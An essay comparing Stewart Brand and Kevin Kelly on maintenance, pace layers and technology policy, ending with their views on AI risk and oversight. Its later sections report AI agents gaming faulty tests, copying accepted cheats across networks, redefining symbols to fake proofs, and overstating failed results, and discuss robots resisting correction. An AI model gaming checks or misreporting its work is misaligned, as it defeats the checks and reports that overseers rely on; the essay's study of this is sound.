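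The fast layers innovate and the slow ones stabilize. A new idea has to survive in the faster layers before it changes the slower ones, so most bad ideas do little lasting damage. The slow layers also limit what the fast ones can do. Brand compares this to a conifer forest, where a needle changes within a year, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries and the whole forest over a thousand years. A storm can strip the needles and leave the forest intact.

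Problems arise when one layer forces another to move at its speed. Brand's example is commerce, which destroys forests, fisheries and aquifers when it rushes nature. Suppose a fish population grows by 5 percent a year and money in the bank earns 8 percent. An owner who cares only about profit, and can catch the fish cheaply, makes the most money by catching them all now and banking the proceeds. Even a sensible, well-informed owner could do this, which is why Brand wants governance and culture to restrain commerce.

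The model is hard to test. Brand called the diagram "a data free document", according to The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*, and the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling, who uses the model, grants that it is neither scientific nor falsifiable. Nature is not always the slowest layer, since an epidemic can spread faster than any government can act. The model also fits awkwardly with Brand's climate policy. He warns that sudden changes of governance produce catastrophes like the French and Russian revolutions, yet he wanted governments to outlaw coal. He could answer that commerce has already pushed nature too fast and that governance has to catch up, but the model doesn't show how fast governance can safely change.

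### The 10,000-year clock

Eno wrote to Brand, "Civilizations with long nows look after things better." A "long now" is a sense of the present that includes the centuries before and after one's own life, and the clock is meant to help people develop it. Danny Hillis first imagined a clock that would tick once a year, with a hand that moved once a century and a cuckoo that came out every thousand years. Anyone who pictures the century hand moving also has to picture somebody there to see it. The foundation also encourages people to think in longer spans by writing years with five digits, as in 02026.

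People also have to look after the clock, which will stop unless they wind it at least every 500 years, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Stewart Brand Takes Us on the Maintenance Race*. Over its intended 10,000-year life, that means at least twenty windings by people its builders will never meet. Nobody knows whether thinking about this changes how anyone behaves, and a person can admire the clock and still neglect repairs at home.

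The clock also seems to conflict with Brand's opinion of nuclear waste. He called it "bonkers" to plan for 10,000 years of storage, because people will have changed greatly within one or two hundred years. The two positions are compatible if the clock is meant to make people feel responsible for the distant future, not to have them plan it in detail. But a steward who leaves dangerous material to his descendants relies on their institutions lasting, which the clock's builders know is hard to arrange.

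### Three sailors and their boats

*Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One* (2026) applies the same concern to ordinary things. Brand uses "maintenance" to mean everything that keeps a thing going, from brushing teeth to tending a city. He doesn't claim to be good at it. In *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley’s Favorite Prophet, on Life’s Most Important Principle*, he told Klein (2026) that he brushed his teeth when he felt like it and lost quite a few.

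The book begins with the *Sunday Times* Golden Globe race of 1968, in which competitors had to sail around the world alone and without outside help. The first to get home would win a trophy, and the fastest would win £5,000. Nine men started and one finished, after 312 days. Brand discussed three of them with the economist Russ Roberts (2026) and summed up each man's approach to maintenance in a phrase.

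Donald Crowhurst hoped for the best. He entered the race late in a hastily built trimaran (a fast boat with three hulls) and shirked maintenance, which he hated. He soon realized the boat would fall apart in the Southern Ocean. He secretly went ashore to have a hull repaired, which broke the rules, and radioed false positions while he stayed in the Atlantic. When he saw that he would be found out, he killed himself.

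Bernard Moitessier prepared for the worst. His steel boat was strong and simple, with steps up the mast so he could reach the top in almost any weather. He did small repairs daily, and his rule was that the boat should be "new every day". He would probably have won both prizes, but he was so happy at sea that he gave up the race and sailed on to Tahiti.

Robin Knox-Johnston, the only sailor to finish the race, dealt with problems as they arose. He had a small, slow wooden boat that he knew well. When he needed solder and had none, he collected the tiny dots of it inside spare light bulbs. Brand told the physicist Sean Carroll that when the self-steering gear broke south of Australia, Knox-Johnston set the sails to hold a course and removed the sideboard from his bunk. If the wind was about to throw the sail across to the other side while he slept, the boat tilted and dumped him on the floor,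 and he went up on deck to reset everything.

Brand concludes that maintenance styles, and not just willpower, made the difference. He also calls the story a fable, which is fair, because three men out of nine can't prove much. Crowhurst's trouble began with a rushed boat and a late start, before he had anything to maintain. Moitessier, the best maintainer of the three, did not win, and the winner got home partly by improvising repairs that Moitessier's boat would not have needed. Crowhurst's lies also affected Nigel Tetley. Believing that Crowhurst was catching up, Tetley drove his damaged trimaran too hard, and it broke up when he had nearly finished.

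### Two rules, and who paid for interchangeable parts

Brand doubts that maintenance has any real laws. Unsung's *Maintenance in this larger sense has nothing optional about it* (2026) quotes the passage in which he offers only "to muse across a representative sample". In conversation with Carroll, however, he gave two general rules. One is to maintain the system a thing belongs to, and the system that contains that one, "at least two levels up". For example, a well-maintained bus is useless without a road, and the road will not last without a town that can pay for it.

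The other rule is that designers should learn from maintainers. A machine can fail in many more ways than it can work, so the people who repair it come to know more about it than those who designed it. The American M16 rifle shows how dangerous it can be to ignore this. In Vietnam it jammed so badly that some soldiers died beside rifles they had taken apart to free a stuck bullet. The AK-47s on the other side were less accurate but easy to clean and fix. In *New section of my MAINTENANCE book is online* (2023), Brand applied the rule to his own work by sending draft chapters to a mailing list of people who study maintenance and asking them to find the bugs.

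Interchangeable parts make repair much easier, because a soldier or farmer can replace a broken part without finding a craftsman to file a new one to fit. Their history is also Brand's best evidence against relying on markets alone. He told Gillespie that the US War Department spent 40 years and millions of dollars getting American manufacturers to produce them. The parts had to be accurate to about a fiftieth of a millimeter, which required machine tools that worked almost automatically. Those methods gave the United States its lead in manufacturing, and Henry Ford later relied on them. Ford allowed no files on his assembly line, since stopping to adjust one part would hold up the rest of the line.

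This is the slow payback that Brand attributes to infrastructure in his pace layers. It also marks a change from the first Catalog's distrust of government. He told Cowen (2022), in *Stewart Brand on Starting Things and Staying Curious*, that the Catalog had led him into "a kind of lazy libertarianism", which he got over when he worked for Governor Jerry Brown of California. The American case does support spending public money on things that pay back too slowly for a private investor. It doesn't prove that private firms would never have done the same, and Brand's own account includes a government that blocked such work. In France, Honoré Blanc was already making muskets with interchangeable parts when the revolutionaries shut him down to protect gunmakers' jobs.

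### Who does the work, and what is worth keeping

When Brand writes that "we" are as gods, he leaves open who decides and who does the chores. He learned something about the second question from the communes of the 1960s, where, he told Klein, the men built domes and expected the women to carry the water, cook the meals and look after the children. Yet reviewers found the same blind spot in his book. Marcin Wichary, whose review is quoted in *On Stewart Brand’s Maintenance*, wished Brand were "more woke". McDowell-Sweet and Travers (2026), in *Maintaining Everything That Matters*, discuss the complaint that the examples come from war and fast cars, although women do much of the work that keeps a society going. Travers adds that maintenance generally has low status, and that convenient services make it easy to forget the people behind them.

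In Brand's partial defense, three of the six historic manuals he discusses were written to break class barriers, including Nicholas Culpeper's *Directory for Midwives* (1651), and later volumes may cover more of women's work. But a wider range of examples would not settle who makes decisions about technology. Tractor makers restrict what farmers may repair, and a government that cooled the Arctic would affect people who had no vote on it. Shannon Mattern had already complained in *Maintenance and Care* that a rather uniform group of economists, engineers and policymakers dominates the discussion of maintenance.

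A different worry is that maintenance can preserve what people ought to replace. Brand denies that maintenance and innovation are opposed. He told Gillespie that the people stuck maintaining something are often the ones who improve it, and that throwing "this stupid thing" away for something better can be part of the process. The Statue of Liberty is a good example from his book. Miller's Book Review's *We Almost Lost the Statue of Liberty, and Other Misadventures in Maintenance* recounts how Gustave Eiffel put asbestos between the copper skin and the iron frame to prevent corrosion, but the asbestos soaked up salt water and made the corrosion worse. By 1981, half the iron structure showed corrosion. Restorers saved the statue by replacing its iron ribs with stainless steel.

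Lee Vinsel and Andrew Russell, who helped found the field of maintenance studies, agree with Brand that innovation itself is not the problem. According to the Kirkus review of *The Innovation Delusion*, they object to "innovation-speak", the sales talk that presents change as good in itself. But they are more willing than Brand to say that some things should be given up. In a passage quoted by getAbstract, they recommend "selective and graceful degrowth" for some infrastructure. Developers and federal agencies often provided the roads and pipes in American suburbs but left the upkeep to towns that may not be able to afford it.

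If maintenance includes replacement, such a town can't decide what to do from the word alone. Brand's rule of looking two levels up is more useful. The town needs to keep its residents supplied with water, and it may do that better by giving up some of the pipes. The rule doesn't determine whose street should lose them or who should pay for the residents to move.

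## What they say about AI, and where they part

Kelly and Brand agree that people should judge a technology by how it behaves in use, and that harms critics only imagine are a poor reason to hold it back. Both therefore reject the usual form of the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until there is good evidence it is safe. They apply the same reasoning to AI but rely on different things to keep it under control.

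### Try it, watch it and fix it

In *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, an essay on The Technium, Kelly argues that a small early test reveals only a technology's direct effects. People who worried about the first cars thought of exploding engines and failing brakes. Smog, suburbs and long commutes came from millions of cars, so a trial of a few cars could not have revealed them. People also keep changing a technology as they use it, so nobody can declare it permanently safe.

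The rule he prefers came from the transhumanist philosopher Max More, who drafted it in 2004. In the wording quoted in *Proactionary principle*, More starts from people's freedom to innovate and wants any proposed restriction weighed against the opportunities it would cost. Kelly reduced More's ten principles to five:

1. Anticipate. Use forecasts, experiments and even science fiction, and imagine as many horrors as glories, but treat the results as a rehearsal, not a verdict.
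2. Assess continually. Keep testing a technology in daily use for as long as it exists.
3. Rank the risks, including natural ones and those of doing nothing. Known threats come before hypothetical ones.
4. Repair harm quickly, and compensate people in proportion to the actual damage.
5. Redirect a harmful technology to a better job instead of banning it.

The last part depends on Kelly's claim that bans mostly move a technology elsewhere. That is often true, but governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has begun to recover.

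In *Whole Earth Discipline*, Brand called his own version the "vigilance principle". It also emphasizes the freedom to try things. People decide what to watch for as a technology spreads, then monitor it using sensors and volunteers with cellphones. Brand's model was Wikipedia, where amateurs monitor each entry and respond within seconds. But few technological accidents are as easy to see and undo as a bad Wikipedia edit.

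Brand applied the same idea to AI in 2026. He told Gillespie that the way to criticize it is to embrace it, experiment with it and try to break it. He considers criticism valid when people have done this and concluded that AI is a blind alley, but he complained that other critics are "just imagining problems". Kelly values imagination more, since he wants people to picture the horrors in advance. Brand's test leaves out people who suffer from a technology they never use, such as those who live beside a highway.

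### Kelly's case against superintelligence

In his *Wired* essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued against the expectation that AI would soon far exceed human minds. The essay is better known by its subtitle, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He made five claims: intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless; neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds; cost will limit the imitation of human thought; no dimension of intelligence is infinite; and intelligence is only one factor in progress.

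Two results from the autumn of 2026 help test these claims. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

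Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions. He points out that a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. The models' success in mathematics and failure in AI research also fit his picture of uneven minds. But this doesn't make "smarter" meaningless. If one mind is better than another at every task people care about, it is smarter however anyone weighs those tasks. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satirical paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, mocked this kind of argument a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. It "proved" that no machine could be larger than a human, partly on the grounds that largeness has no single clear meaning.

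Kelly's claim that no mind is general-purpose has held up worst. He argued that engineers always face tradeoffs, so a mind built to do everything would lose to specialists. Yet people use Claude to write letters and software, and it helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. A specialized program can still be more efficient for a narrow job such as arithmetic, but the tradeoff is much weaker than Kelly expected.

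Kelly's claim about cost applies to machines that think like people. He argued that the material a mind runs on affects what it can do quickly, so only something like living tissue would think much like a human. Neither result is evidence for or against this claim. The claim is also a weak objection to superintelligence, which need not resemble human thought. As Kelly himself says, engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings, and aircraft now fly faster than any bird.

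Kelly is probably right that no ability is infinite, but superintelligence requires only a limit well above the human level. He asked why people could not already be at the maximum. They were not there in mathematics, at least, because they had gone 167 years without settling the Riemann hypothesis. He also found no evidence in 2017 that AI was improving exponentially, though he admitted that nobody had a good measure of intelligence.

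Kelly's fifth claim has held up best. He rejects "thinkism", the belief that enough intelligence can quickly solve any problem, because cells take time to grow and physicists need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof without a laboratory. The Riemann proof, for example, was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language designed for such checking.

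Epoch AI's result fits Kelly's argument less well than it seems to. Kelly doubted that an AI could make a smarter AI just by thinking, without experiments. The models Epoch AI tested could run experiments and still fell far short, so the problem was their research ability. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, which leaves open whether they could have invented it.

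Kelly admitted that he could be wrong and agreed that engineers should try to make AI friendly. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid strike, a risk he thought deserved some attention but should not govern policy. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a strike from craters and orbits, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. Kelly's claim that superintelligence was "highly unlikely" therefore rested mainly on his five arguments, and at least two of them are now much weaker.

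### Many minds, and whether they are honest

In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) is less certain than he was in 2017. He still expects thousands of kinds of minds, built for jobs from proving theorems to managing the climate. But he now says that nobody knows whether intelligence has one dimension or many, although his 2017 argument depended on the answer. He compares today's AI to early steam engines, which engineers tinkered with for decades before they learned that power comes from a difference in temperature. Developers are trying to align AI, or give it the goals people want, by "unscientific trial and error". Kelly recommends trial and error for technology in general, but he suspects that developers will need a theory to align AI.

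Kelly also doubted that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could match human creativity. In a passage quoted in *June 2026 AI links* (2026), he calls their knowledge superhuman but says they will probably need to learn continuously, as brains do, to reach that kind of insight. The Riemann proof, which came five months later, makes his doubt harder to defend. It doesn't settle the matter, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to an account the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published in November 2026.

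In *AIs Want to Be Honest*, Kelly proposes that LLMs tend toward truth. He starts from science, where a new fact has to fit with everything else people know. LLMs learn from an enormous body of text in which true statements mostly support one another. Textbooks, maps and novels all identify London as the capital of England, so that fact gains weight and helps the model judge other claims. Falsehoods fit less well with the rest of the text. Kelly regards hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs invent, as an unwanted consequence of creativity, and expects additional models to catch most of them.

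But a coherent system can be false. Medieval astronomers put the Earth at the center of theirs, and it still predicted the planets' positions fairly well. Sources may also agree only because they copied the same source. If a thousand web pages repeat one mistaken encyclopedia entry, a model may treat a single error as a thousand confirmations. Kelly can answer that errors become harder to sustain as knowledge grows, because they have to fit with more of it. Science corrects itself this way, but the correction usually starts with a new observation, and a model that learns only from text can't use that observation until someone writes it down.

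A model may also have the right information and not report it accurately. Epoch AI found that the models' write-ups of their failed research overstated the results. Kelly concedes that the tendency toward truth "was not inevitable", because teams of engineers and philosophers worked hard to produce it. If so, honesty is less like a natural tendency of AI than something people have to maintain.

In *A Catechism for Robots*, Kelly (2026) drafts moral instruction for robots that have lasting memories and a good deal of autonomy. Their core values are honesty and humility, but Kelly doesn't think honesty is enough, because a truthful answer to a question about biological weapons could be disastrous. The robots should also do no harm, distrust certainty and always disclose that they are robots. They should heed people to the extent that those people are doing good, and challenge anyone who intends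 harm, including harm to the robots themselves.

A robot with a mistaken idea of good might resist the people trying to correct it. Kelly's safeguard is humility, but that works only if the same faulty training still made the robot humble. He also tells robots that almost everything they have done can be reversed. That may encourage them to repair their mistakes, but it is bad guidance for the few actions that can't be undone.

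### Gardening a swarm of AIs

In *Swarm Intelligence*, Kelly (2026) applies his old idea of swarm systems to AI fifty years from now. He expects countless AIs, some no smarter than an insect, in cars, kitchens and doors. They will depend on one another and together think in ways that none of them can alone. No company or government will control the whole system, and when it causes harm there may be nobody to blame. Too many connections could paralyze the system and too few could break it apart, so he considers sudden collapse a prime danger.

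Kelly thinks people should manage such a system as gardeners would, planting many kinds of minds, separating them with fences and permissions, and cultivating the ones that behave well. An immune system would find and isolate parasites and scams.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) shows how hard this could be. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

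Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see its six neighbors' code from the previous round. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

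Detection alone would not be enough to stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied it, although nearly all of them saw it marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12 percent instead of 30. They were more effective before the system accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it.

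Some of the results favor Kelly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which supports developing several kinds of AI minds. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival model, so people overseeing AI can't rely on a model's brand.

These were all programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm that found a cheat on its own. One agent, which was supposed to prove mathematical conjectures, discovered that it could make a statement trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

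In both cases the agents copied one another, but people had designed the check that rewarded the cheating. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Gardening can therefore work only if somebody maintains the checks, and a swarm will not necessarily do that itself.

### Brand's comparison with gas and nuclear weapons

When Gillespie asked Brand for the strongest criticism of AI, Brand replied, "I don't think of that." He said he knew many of the people who would, and trusted them to investigate how AI could go wrong. He expected them to prevent some of the problems but not all, and said some would probably be "pretty calamitous", after which people would negotiate.

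His example is weapons. He said that armed forces always adopt new technologies, and that AI may follow the path of poison gas, which became taboo after a while, or of nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. He gave much of the credit for nuclear restraint to mutual assured destruction, in which each side can still strike back after an attack.

Both examples show that people can learn to restrain a dangerous weapon, but only after many deaths. Gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War before the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use, and Iraq used it again in the 1980s. Nuclear restraint relied on treaties as well as fear. The treaties limited testing and the spread of the weapons, and inspectors could look for uranium plants, which are large and hard to hide. But a copy of an AI model fits on a few disks, so a taboo on its misuse would require new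 ways of finding out who had broken it.

Brand's trust in the experts is reasonable as a division of labor, since no one can study everything. But it is odd for someone who thinks designers should listen to the people who repair their machines. Repairers need access to the machine, and the companies that build the most advanced AI decide who gets it.

### Failures that nobody notices or survives

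The main objection to both men is that people can learn from a failure only if they notice it and survive it. As Kelly's own example of cars shows, a technology's worst effects may appear only once it is everywhere, when it is hardest to give up. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. Continual monitoring helps if people know what to measure, but a model's inflated reports of its results can mislead the people monitoring it.

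Survival is the harder condition to meet. Suppose each new generation of a technology has a 1 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster. The chance of getting through 100 generations is then 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Each success would seem to confirm that trying things is safe, and nobody could learn from the disaster once it happened.

Kelly's principle handles the risk of human extinction by AI badly. It puts known threats ahead of hypothetical ones, and extinction will remain hypothetical unless it happens. Compensating people for actual damage doesn't help if no one survives. This objection justifies stricter rules for the few technologies whose failures might be widespread or irreparable, but it doesn't justify stopping every new technology, because most failures are local and people can repair them.

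Some people building AI think it belongs among those few. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10 percent. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, said that the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed but that competition kept them building it.

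Gilman published these warnings alongside a podcast interview with Kelly, who made fun of the idea that AI will either create heaven on earth or kill everyone. "There's like nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me," he said. That is a fair criticism of much of the public argument, which leaves out possibilities such as his protopia, a future of small gains and new problems. But it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10 percent and so leaves almost 90 percent for everything else. Gilman reports a better objection, that the figure has no real basis, but this applies equally to Kelly's "highly unlikely".

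Kelly also told Gilman that a singularity, a change as large as the arrival of language, can be recognized only in retrospect. If so, continual assessment could miss the change that matters most. Brand's confidence that people will negotiate after a calamity has a similar weakness. According to Gilman, the head of an AI company told the computer scientist Stuart Russell that governments would not act until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that such a disaster was the best available outcome.

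### Where they disagree

Brand and Kelly disagree about how far technology's course is already set. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, another 2026 essay, Kelly predicts that AI will move from giant data centers to devices that people own. He says the cost of a given capability halves every six or seven months. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $300 in ten years. If the halving took a year instead, the same run would cost about $100,000, so his prediction depends on the pace continuing. He would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four. Brand also considers some things inevitable, including the military use of AI, but he expects people to negotiate limits on what follows.

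Brand's remedy would be harder to apply in Kelly's future, where anyone could train a powerful AI at home, because there would be far more people to persuade and watch. States could negotiate over nuclear weapons partly because few of them could build any. Kelly is right, though, that leaving AI to a handful of companies gives them a great deal of power, and Brand says little about how to prevent that.

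They also differ on how much deliberate care and public institutions must add to self-organization. Kelly expects protocols, insurance and ways of rating AIs to develop around the swarm, but says little about who will enforce them. Brand relies more on government, in both his pace layers and his history of interchangeable parts.

The contrast is weaker than these positions suggest. Brand endorses the physicist David Deutsch's view of progress, in which problems are inevitable but people can solve them with enough knowledge, which is close to Kelly's protopia. Brand's vigilance principle relies on volunteers organizing themselves, much as a swarm would. Kelly says that gardening requires "constant intervention", which is nearly what Brand means by maintenance. In 2026 Kelly also proposed two years of compulsory national service for young Americans, at about $450 billion a year. They would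 clear brush, look after parks and organize public records, partly to train a public AI.

Brand and Kelly still differ mostly over what to do when nobody volunteers. Someone has to write the hidden tests that Vaid recommends, keep them secret and replace them when agents learn to beat them. Kelly expects this kind of work to become a business opportunity. But the American manufacturers in Brand's history did not produce interchangeable parts until the War Department paid for the attempt.
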